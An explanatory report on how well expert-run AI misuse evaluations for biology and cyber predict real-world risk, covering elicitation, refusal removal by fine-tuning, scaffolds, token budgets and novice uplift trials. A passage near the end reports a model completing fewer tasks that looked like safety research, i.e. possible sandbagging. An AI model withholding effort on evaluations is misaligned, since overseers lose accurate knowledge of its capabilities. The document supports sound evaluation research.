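# How well AI misuse evaluations under expert elicitation predict real-world risk

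## What do misuse evaluations measure, and what would it mean for them to predict risk?

A misuse evaluation tests how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help a person deliberately cause harm, such as by releasing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AI developers and government institutes run these tests before a model's release, usually with skilled testers and with the model's refusals switched off. The results can seem to conflict. The best models outscore specialist virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, yet in a randomised trial, novices with access to such models completed a laboratory workflow no more often than novices with only the internet.

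Both results can be right because they measured different things, neither of which was harm. The written test measured which questions a model can answer, and the trial measured what untrained people managed to do in a laboratory with a model and limited time.

### Terms

A model's capability is what it can do on a given kind of task when conditions suit it. Testers never see capability directly. They see performance on particular attempts, and that performance depends on how they set the model up. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Expert elicitation, in AI testing, is elicitation by skilled testers under favourable conditions. (In other fields the phrase refers to polling experts for probability estimates, a separate practice better called expert judgement.)

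Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, distinguish it from harm caused by an AI system acting on its own in ways nobody wanted. They consider misuse easier to test, because evaluators only need to find the abilities that human attackers could draw out.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to stop a deployed model from helping with harm. A test with safeguards off measures the model itself rather than the product that people can reach, which includes the safeguards. A threat model states who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. Without one, a score is hard to interpret, because a model's skill at solving laboratory problems matters a great deal to a trained biologist who lacks one technique but very little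 to someone with no laboratory.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet, but organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to what bad actors could do in the real world. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the change in performance from one model version to the next, measured without human participants. A reported uplift may therefore be a comparison between models rather than between people.

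### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers distinguish a treatment's efficacy, which is its effect under ideal conditions of use, from its effectiveness, which is its effect as people ordinarily use it.

The distinction grew out of an argument about the purpose of clinical trials. *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) argued that most trials of treatments were badly formulated because their designers had not decided which of two problems to solve. An explanatory trial tests a hypothesis about how a treatment acts, while a pragmatic trial helps someone choose between treatments. According to *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, the shorthand of "ideal" versus "real-world" conditions came later, for instance from the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1978.

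*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, from the James Lind Library, retells the two statisticians' own example of a cancer treatment in which 30 days of chemotherapy sensitise the tumour to radiotherapy. To learn whether the chemotherapy makes radiotherapy work better, investigators should delay the comparison group's radiotherapy until day 31, so that the chemotherapy is the only difference. To learn which treatment doctors should give, they should start the comparison group's radiotherapy at once, because a doctor who had chosen radiotherapy alone would not wait a month. The two designs use the same patients and treatments but may give different answers.

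A misuse study involves a similar choice about what the comparison group can use. Comparing people who use a model with people who have no reference material shows whether the model holds useful knowledge. Testers can find out whether the model changes what people can do by letting the comparison group use search engines, textbooks and everything else it would normally have.

Designers of explanatory trials favour the treatment wherever they can. They select patients with the most room to improve, leave out those who take their medicine irregularly, give the highest safe dose and monitor everyone closely. *Making trials matter* mentions one large heart trial that dropped nearly one in ten of its remaining patients during a run-in period before the main trial, because of side effects, missed doses or withdrawn consent. Expert elicitation is similar, but testers give the model its best chance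 to show a harmful ability rather than a benefit.

Few trials are purely explanatory or purely pragmatic. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) has designers score nine features of a trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic): eligibility, recruitment, setting, the expertise and resources behind the treatment, flexibility in delivering it, flexibility in how far participants must adhere to it, intensity of follow-up, relevance of the main outcome to participants, and how much of the data the main analysis includes. A trial of drugs for Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, gets a 2 for eligibility, partly because a hospital specialist had to confirm each case, whereas in ordinary care a general practitioner makes the diagnosis.

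A typical expert-elicited misuse test would score 1 or 2 on almost every dimension of this scale. The testers are specialists with engineering support, their employer keeps them at the task, the outcome is a score, and the analysis may count only the best of several attempts. A trial with novices would score higher on eligibility, but it would still differ from ordinary use and score low on setting and adherence if the participants worked to a timetable in a supervised laboratory.

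Loudon and colleagues report widespread concern that explanatory trials predict real-world effectiveness poorly. They also repeat Schwartz and Lellouch's old complaint that researchers who want to inform a decision tend to design explanatory trials by default. The same complaint can be made about misuse evaluations, because developers want to decide whether and how to release a model, but the tests mostly establish what is possible with it.

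A negative result under favourable conditions is better evidence about ordinary use than a positive one. According to *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials*, a treatment that does not work under favourable conditions will not work under ordinary ones, but success under favourable conditions does not generalise. By the same reasoning, a model that gives no useful help to experts who push it hard should give none to novices. This inference holds only if the test conditions were favourable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) made this point in comments on draft US guidance, saying that benchmarks can suggest a danger that other tests do not confirm, and that easy tests with poor elicitation can miss a real one. Barnett and Thiergart, who also work at MIRI, give a strict version of the condition, which is that evaluators have to be better than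 attackers at finding dangerous capabilities.

### Perfect use and typical use

Contraception is a useful example because health services publish separate failure rates for perfect and typical use. The Guttmacher Institute defines perfect-use rates as covering only women who use a method consistently and correctly. Typical-use rates cover all women who use it, including those who forget or make mistakes. Both count pregnancies in the first 12 months.

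The NHS's *How well contraception works at preventing pregnancy* lists condoms as 98% effective with perfect use and 82% effective with typical use. This means that out of 100 women relying on condoms for a year, about 2 would become pregnant with perfect use and about 18 with typical use. The combined pill is over 99% effective with perfect use and 91% with typical use, while the contraceptive implant is over 99% effective in both cases.

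The failure rates of condoms and the implant differ by less than two percentage points with perfect use, but by at least 17 with typical use. The second difference can't be worked out from the first, because it depends on how hard each method is to use correctly and how much a lapse matters, and an implant leaves its user almost nothing to get wrong. Two AI models with the same score under expert elicitation could likewise differ widely with ordinary users, if one needs careful questioning and the other gives most of the help unprompted. The gap between expert and ordinary use of AI may also narrow over time as models require less skill from their users.

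Typical use depends on the users as well as the product, and official estimates of how often it fails differ even for a product as familiar as the contraceptive pill. *U.S. Selected Practice Recommendations for Contraceptive Use, 2024* (Curtis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives about 7 pregnancies per 100 users in the first year for combined hormonal methods, which include the pill, while the NHS gives 9.

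The perfect-use figure has another weakness that also appears in trials of AI. People who use a method well may differ from everyone else in other ways. Trialists deal with this by using "intention to treat" analysis, which counts every participant in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed the instructions. A "per-protocol" analysis counts only those who did. The James Lind Library traces intention-to-treat analysis to Schwartz and Lellouch, who reasoned that patients abandon treatments in real life too, so a pragmatic trial should keep them in the count. The choice of which patients to count can change a trial's conclusion. In one trial of a drug for heart-attack survivors, the investigators had left out some patients, and when a statistician put them back at the request of the US drug regulator, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

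Suppose a trial gives a model to 100 novices and withholds it from 100 others. Without the model, 8 people finish the task. In the group with the model, 60 people use it as instructed and 12 of them finish, while the other 40 hardly open it and 2 finish. The completion rate for everyone given the model is therefore 14%, compared with 8% for the group without it. The 14% is the fair estimate of what happens when people like these get access. Among those who followed instructions, the rate is 20%, an apparent gain of 12 points, but these 60 people are diligent and might have beaten 8% without the model. The 20% is still of some interest as a rough, biased indication of what a persistent user could achieve, since a person planning an attack may well be persistent.

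### From a test score to harm

Several things have to happen before an ability measured in a test leads to harm. Someone must intend the harm and gain access to a capable enough model, which may mean getting past its safeguards. The model must give correct help that this person can recognise as correct and act on. The person must also carry out every other step of the plan, such as finding money and materials, learning manual skills and continuing after failures. Even then, the attempt can fail if the developer notices the account, a supplier refuses an order, the police intervene or the target's defences hold.

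If any of these steps is missing, the harm does not occur, so a large improvement in a model's help changes little when the real obstacle is another step. But the steps are not independent. Better help might lead more people to try, or let someone work without a skilled accomplice, which leaves fewer chances of detection. Numerical risk models assign a probability to each step. Without such a model, an evaluation score does not show how much risk has changed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledged this difficulty in its first draft guidance on misuse. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software trade association, list the unclear link between measured capability and potential harm among the challenges in that draft.

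Each type of test covers a different part of the path to harm. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions or tasks. An expert red team probes a model for harmful help in open-ended sessions. In an agent task, the model carries out a piece of work itself, using software called a scaffold that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. A human trial compares how people perform with and without the model. An incident record documents real attacks.

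| Type of test | Steps it covers | Steps it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether the model can give correct help, on questions that someone else has framed | Intent, access, the person's use of the answers, practical work, prevention |
| Expert red team | The best help a specialist can get; also access, if safeguards are on | Intent, help as a novice would get it, most practical work, prevention outside the model |
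| Agent task | Help, together with the work that software can do | Intent, physical work and, in many designs, active defenders |
| Human trial | Whether a defined group gets useful help and completes the tasks studied | Intent, steps outside the study, prevention; also access, if the organisers supply an unguarded model |
| Incident record | Every step, in cases that came to light | Attempts that nobody noticed or linked to AI; what the attacker would have done without it |

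Only the incident record provides evidence about intent. Participants in a trial are volunteers doing a task the organisers have made safe, and their motivation may be weaker or stronger than an attacker's. The incident record is also skewed, because it includes only detected attacks and careful attackers are harder to detect.

### Absolute and counterfactual results

An absolute result measures what a person can do with the model, while a counterfactual result measures how much the model adds to what that person could have done without it. Suppose 30% of novices with a model write a plan that specialists judge workable. What this absolute result means for risk depends on the comparison group. If 28% of novices succeed with a search engine instead, the model has added 2 percentage points, whereas it has added 25 points if only 5% succeed that way.

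A finding that a model beats specialists on a benchmark is an absolute result, even though it involves a comparison. A counterfactual result would compare a person who has the model with a similar person who does not.

Choosing the comparison is hard because the tools people "would otherwise have" now include other AI models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline already has AI assistance. This omission can hide gradual gains in ability. If each new model adds only a little to what people could do with its predecessor, every release may pass a counterfactual test while an ordinary person's absolute ability rises a lot.

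The same guidelines contain a template for stating a trial's result. The statement has to include the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its margin of error, the comparison and the study period, and add that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. A claim that does not fit the template usually goes further than the study supports. For example, "The model gives novices expert ability" lacks a task, a comparison and a size of effect.

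### Construct, internal and external validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. If graders score written attack plans, and the model makes participants' plans longer and more fluent but no more feasible, the scores rise even though participants are no more able to carry out an attack. Benchmarks have a related problem. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, testers can expect a similar rate on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. A narrow test can also understate risk, since it may miss a way of working that an attacker would find.

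Internal validity is the degree to which a study supports the claim that the model caused the difference between the groups. Random assignment normally secures it, but in AI trials, members of the internet-only group may secretly use a chatbot. If the chatbot helps them, the gap between the groups shrinks and the model looks less dangerous than it is. A developer may also update the model partway through the trial, so that participants don't all use the same version.

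External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Results from students who spend a few weeks in a supervised laboratory with last year's model may not carry over to a determined person with a newer model, a year to spare and no supervisor. The trial could underestimate what that person can do, because they have more time and better tools, or overestimate it, because the students have a working laboratory and staff who keep it safe.

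Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. A well-run randomised trial gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question" if its outcome is badly chosen.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks

Unlike patients in a trial, who do not look for ways around its findings, people who misuse AI adapt. They switch to another model when one refuses, share methods that work and choose targets that suit the help they can get. A single shared method could bring ordinary users close to expert performance within days, whereas the failure rate of condoms does not change that quickly. A pragmatic trial also needs participants who resemble the eventual users, and nobody has a good description of the people who would misuse AI. Abbate and Lekas list the difficulty of profiling malicious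 actors among the other challenges in NIST's draft.

Medical trials mostly estimate averages, which suit a health service that treats thousands of people. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* cautions that an average gives no specific answer for an individual patient. Misuse risk may depend on the individual. A model that does nothing for 99 participants and helps one a great deal would show a small average effect. If that one person resembles a likely attacker, the average is the wrong measure.

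A drug keeps the same formula, but an AI model may have a successor before a trial of it is published, and users' skill with AI changes in the meantime. Drug trials have to allow for patients who know they are being watched, while AI trials also have to allow for models that can detect a test. Some models can tell an evaluation from real deployment and behave differently in each, according to the press release for the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026)).

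The largest difference is that the NHS can count pregnancies, while no researcher can run a trial with an epidemic as its outcome. Mass-casualty attacks are also so rare that years without one are weak evidence about whether a new model has changed the odds. An evaluation would predict risk in the fullest sense if it gave a yearly rate of attacks of a given size that later events could confirm. It would still be useful if it only ranked models correctly by the harm they go on to enable, or if a low score reliably meant low risk. Nobody can check any of these predictions against events for biological catastrophe, but researchers can check whether results at one point on the path to harm predict results at the next, for example whether benchmark scores predict how novices perform in a laboratory. Cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to compare what models do in tests more directly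 with what attackers do with them.

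## How do experts draw out a model's best performance, and does the result bound what an attacker could do?

Testers who ask a model one plain question usually underestimate what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

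Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that too little elicitation misses abilities that do not appear under default settings. It also warns that too much tuning to one set of questions can cause overfitting, where the set-up does well only on those questions. The guidance therefore asks testers to record every change, their reason for it and its effect on the score.

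AISI's protocol is a checklist for its researchers. They choose a baseline and an analysis in advance, run a pilot study, keep the material they tune on separate from the test, and report both failed and successful techniques. They also fix major failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI adds that elicitation can represent attackers with different levels of technical ability, knowledge of the field, and computing budgets.

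### Refusals, prompts and tools

Testers often start with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has trained not to refuse. Otherwise, a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused them. After further training removed the refusals and made the model better at biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

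Next, testers may prompt the model to plan its work or split a task into parts. They may also have it write several answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise each other's answers. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so NAAIMES advises that testers looking for best performance can vary the prompts between models, as long as they score all the answers in the same way.

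Tools such as a command line or a web browser let a model act on its ideas and look things up. The scaffold, the software that connects the model to these tools, can greatly affect performance. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had a very small model look for nine flaws that they had planted in a piece of software. With a scaffold that included hand-made components for detecting and checking flaws, the model found all nine. Without those components, it found none by the stricter of two measures and two by the looser one. The paper also cites another team's work, in which the same model's pass rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

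A high score may therefore reflect the testers' software more than the model. Attackers who have the model but no comparable scaffold will do worse until they build one or someone publishes one. But tools do not always help. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a browser on cybersecurity challenges, 74% of the time it did not try to browse, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

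### More computation per task

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can use on each task. Until late 2025 the cap rarely made much difference to cyber tests, because most models got stuck well before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, found that newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. A model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, a little over 5 in this example.

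AISI has since tested models released up to April 2026, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It also estimates time horizons, here meaning how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

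The benefit of a larger inference budget varies widely between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 with much larger budgets than published tests normally allow. The table shows the average gain on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual maximum budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
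|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computing tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Computation still matters for software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. Testers already allow large budgets for them, and AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even with a budget hundreds of times larger. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code, and does little when feedback is weak or absent. If so, the large gains in cyber tests are a poor guide to gains in biology, where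 many checks require a laboratory.

Attempting a single cyber task takes little money. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Evaluations are expensive because testers run many tasks many times. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at high token budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at low budgets about those with fewer resources. At these prices, though, many individuals could afford the high budgets too.

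### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task, and the tries are independent. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 5% chance of success (p) and there are 50 tries (k), the chance that every try fails is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of at least one success is about 92%.

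This calculation assumes that the task has the same 5% chance of success on every try. An average of 5% across 100 tasks could instead mean that the model always solves five of them and never solves the other 95, in which case 50 tries would solve no more tasks than one would. Most real test sets fall in between. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges at least once. If every try at every challenge had a 5% chance of success, about 27 tries per challenge would be enough.

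Repeated attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise a success. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, a person who receives 50 answers and picks one at random still has only a 5% chance of picking a correct one. Software is often easy to check, because the user can run it and see whether it works. A laboratory protocol is much harder to check. The user has to carry it out, which takes time and materials, and cannot tell from a failure whether the protocol was wrong or they made a mistake. If each check took two weeks, testing 50 protocols one after another would take almost two years.

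McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this kind of feedback helps the models themselves. They let models submit many answers to each question, in one condition with feedback on whether each answer was correct and in the other without. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the 9.3 overstates the benefit, because the scoring gave credit if any submission was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

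Testers can try having a model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer, instead of having to recognize the correct one. Wallace and colleagues tried this on a set of multiple-choice biology questions and saw no improvement.

Failed attempts can also get an attacker detected. Wallace and colleagues consider hundreds of tries feasible for a well-resourced attacker working on a private copy of some software, but they think needing that many would likely deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Test scores that count the best of many attempts don't reflect this risk.

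### The bounding argument

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, gives an argument for treating the results of expert testing as an upper limit on misuse. The developer picks a red team to stand in for the attackers it is worried about. If the team is at least as skilled as those attackers and works at least as hard, it should get at least as much out of the model. So if the team fails at a harmful task, the attackers should fail too. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and be more skilled. A developer can use this comparison to try to check Barnett and Thiergart's condition that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities.

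The argument holds only if the model and its surroundings stay as they were during the test. Clymer recognises that they change, since researchers keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests periodically and restrict access if they show greater risk. A model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, cannot be recalled, and no red team can test everything that the research community might do with it in the following years.

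It is also hard to show that a red team's effort is comparable to that of attackers. Ten testers working full time for two weeks put in about 800 hours. A thousand hobbyists would exceed this in an afternoon, and they can share what they find. Clymer responds that a red team can read published methods too, so it should stay ahead of lone attackers even if it cannot match the whole community. This is reasonable for lone attackers with few resources, but much less convincing for a state's intelligence service, which may have better specialists than the developer and does not publish its methods.

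The last assumption is that performance on a proxy task predicts performance in a real attack. Testers cannot carry out a real attack, so they extrapolate from a proxy, such as questions about laboratory problems or a hacking puzzle. The red team may be better than attackers at the proxy but worse at the real task, for example because an attacker has worked inside the target organisation. This uncertainty would remain even if testers could compare the two groups' skill and effort perfectly.

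### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

OpenAI tried to meet these conditions in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss with open weights. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this missed the main danger, because determined attackers can train the refusals away and then train the model further for harmful tasks. They did both themselves, making one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

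They modelled an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget that could run to millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the results with those of three other open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, to create known biological threats.

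The training raised biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. Even so, the biology version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's internal tests, by one point, and remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. The cybersecurity version hardly improved and did no better than o3 on any test. Every model scored 0% on simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers then tried several other elicitation methods, but none added more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, rather than a lack of cybersecurity knowledge.

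OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High threshold in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to existing risk is therefore more cautious, because better-trained rivals would have made its contribution look even smaller.

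The study is a serious attempt to bound what an attacker could do, since few criminals could match OpenAI's training methods or spend as much. But it lists ways in which it may have fallen short of the maximum. The training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and the scaffolds were simple. Someone could also train the model on the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The team could estimate the resources of an attacker in August 2025, but the weights remain available to people with later tools.

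### Why an elicited score may be only a lower bound

These limitations support a more sceptical view that testing establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone who tries harder, or tries later with better methods, may get better performance from the model. No one has a reliable way to measure how close a given test came to the model's maximum.

For some tests, there is direct evidence that elicitation did not come close to the model's best performance. AISI notes that if a model's score is still rising when testers stop, the reported figure is a lower bound. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the scores of all ten models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. Falling prices will also let more people afford larger token budgets, even if the models do not change.

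The two views can be reconciled if testers say which attackers their results cover, and for how long. No finite amount of testing can establish that a model cannot help anyone do X. A well-resourced red team can, however, support the claim that a small group with $50,000 and today's published tools could not get the model to do X, though the claim needs retesting as the tools improve. The claim is stronger if scores levelled off as the testers added effort. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", meaning the amount of computation testers need to use before a model stops solving new tasks, and on ways to forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones. Even when scores level off, this only shows that more of the same kind of effort would not help, and a new scaffold could still raise them.

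### What failures and successes show

As in medical trials, a failure under favourable conditions is more informative than a success. Wallace and colleagues write that poor performance on their hacking puzzles and simulated networks strongly indicates that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks on its own, while good performance does not guarantee that it has reached the High threshold.

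In a made-up example, testers think there is a 20% chance that a model could help with a certain real attack. With strong elicitation, a model that could help passes the test 95% of the time, and one that could not still passes 40% of the time because the test is easier than the attack. A failure then lowers the probability that the model could help from 20% to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to about 37%.

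Now suppose the elicitation is weak, so that a model that could help passes only half the time and one that could not passes 20% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the model could help from 20% to only 14%. The value of a reassuring result therefore depends mostly on how hard the testers tried, and readers cannot judge the result unless the testers report their effort.

### Old models, weak set-ups and withheld effort

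Published research often falls well short of strong elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched a database for papers about language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 qualified as evaluations. The study compared the models in these papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The gap to the best available model was growing by about 4 points a year.

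The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not state when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about using recent models, so this smaller figure may not be typical either.

The paper also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full papers on such models stated whether it was on. Small weaknesses in a set-up can add up. If nine separate choices each kept 90% of a model's performance and acted independently, only 39% would remain. In practice the choices interact, and a strength in one can make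 up for a weakness in another.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a better model. They covered medicine, law, coding, education and science rather than misuse. But misuse studies face similar publication delays, so an old result that "AI" gave attackers no help may describe a model that few people still use.

A model can also score below its ability because it withholds effort. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a November 2026 report in which OpenAI compared the model's performance on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of graded items when the tasks looked like safety research and about 16% when they looked like capabilities research, though OpenAI did not find evidence that it did so strategically. If a model did the same in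 a misuse test, testers could mistake reluctance for inability, and removing its open refusals might not help.

Training a model on similar tasks may stop it from deliberately underperforming on a test, because the training rewards success. This works only if the model also underperforms during training, so a model that does so only on one unusual test might continue. Testers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as a model failing easy questions on a dangerous topic but answering harder ones on a related topic.

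### Why benchmarks can overstate ability

Benchmarks can also make a model look more capable than it would be in practice. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, give several reasons. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so developers can raise scores without improving the model as much elsewhere. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, often leak into training data. Scoring rules can also reward bad habits. A multiple-choice medical test rewards guessing when the answer is uncertain, which would be dangerous with a patient.

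Benchmarks also leave out much of the messiness of real work, such as incomplete instructions and changing conditions. But some kinds of messiness lower scores for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. An agent might fail a task because it runs into a CAPTCHA or a website's rate limit, while a human attacker could get past such an obstacle in a minute and let the agent continue.

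Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding a few long, realistic tasks in which people can step in to remove incidental obstacles. In their first experiment, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The experiment cost about $1,000, including $25 for development.

As the authors acknowledge, a single success of this kind shows that something is feasible but not how reliably it happens. An agent with a 20% success rate could still succeed in a single trial. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting success rates for a given amount of money or number of attempts wherever testers can afford to measure them. Reliability matters less for misuse when an attacker can retry cheaply and unnoticed, because a small chance of success each time may be enough. An attacker with only one opportunity needs a model that works reliably.

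## How much of a model's ability do ordinary users obtain?

Strong elicitation shows what a model can do for skilled testers, but most people type a question, read the answer and perhaps ask a follow-up. To measure how much of a model's ability these users obtain, researchers need scores on the same task for the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model. The person working alone usually has the internet but no AI.

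The share of the model's advantage that users realise is:

(person with model − person alone) / (model alone − person alone)

If people score 20% alone, the model scores 80% alone, and people with the model score 50%, the share is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or one half. A share of 0 means the model made no difference, and a share of 1 means people with the model did as well as the model alone. The share exceeds 1 if people with the model beat the model alone, and it is negative if people do worse with the model than without it. It is informative only when the model alone clearly outperforms people alone, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

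*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical work with pathogens. Novices scored 10.4% with only the internet and 41.3% with AI models, while the models alone averaged 41.1%. The share is (41.3 − 10.4) / (41.1 − 10.4), or about 1.01, so the novices obtained essentially all of the average model's advantage. The share would be lower if measured against the best model.

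### Novices on biology tasks

The study, by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, covered eight sets of tasks. Ten participants, mostly from non-science backgrounds such as English and film, answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 participants, who had science backgrounds and could program, to work with or without AI, usually on a single long coding task. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the models' answers.

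Accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for novices with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

Novices with models did better than the comparison group on seven of the eight task sets. The two groups did about equally well on the other, a long virology task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the benefit of a model that could find and summarise it.

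On four of the task sets, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests. The comparison does not show how the experts would have done with equal time or with the same models.

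The models alone often beat both groups.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models beat the best model alone. The novices had up to four hours per question, several models and a tool that wrote research reports from the web, whereas the models alone answered from a single prompt with no worked examples. The model-alone scores in this study therefore come from fairly weak elicitation, and stronger elicitation would probably have lowered the share of the models' ability that novices appeared to obtain. A few participants also found the exam questions posted online, and the researchers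 stopped collecting data on that test early.

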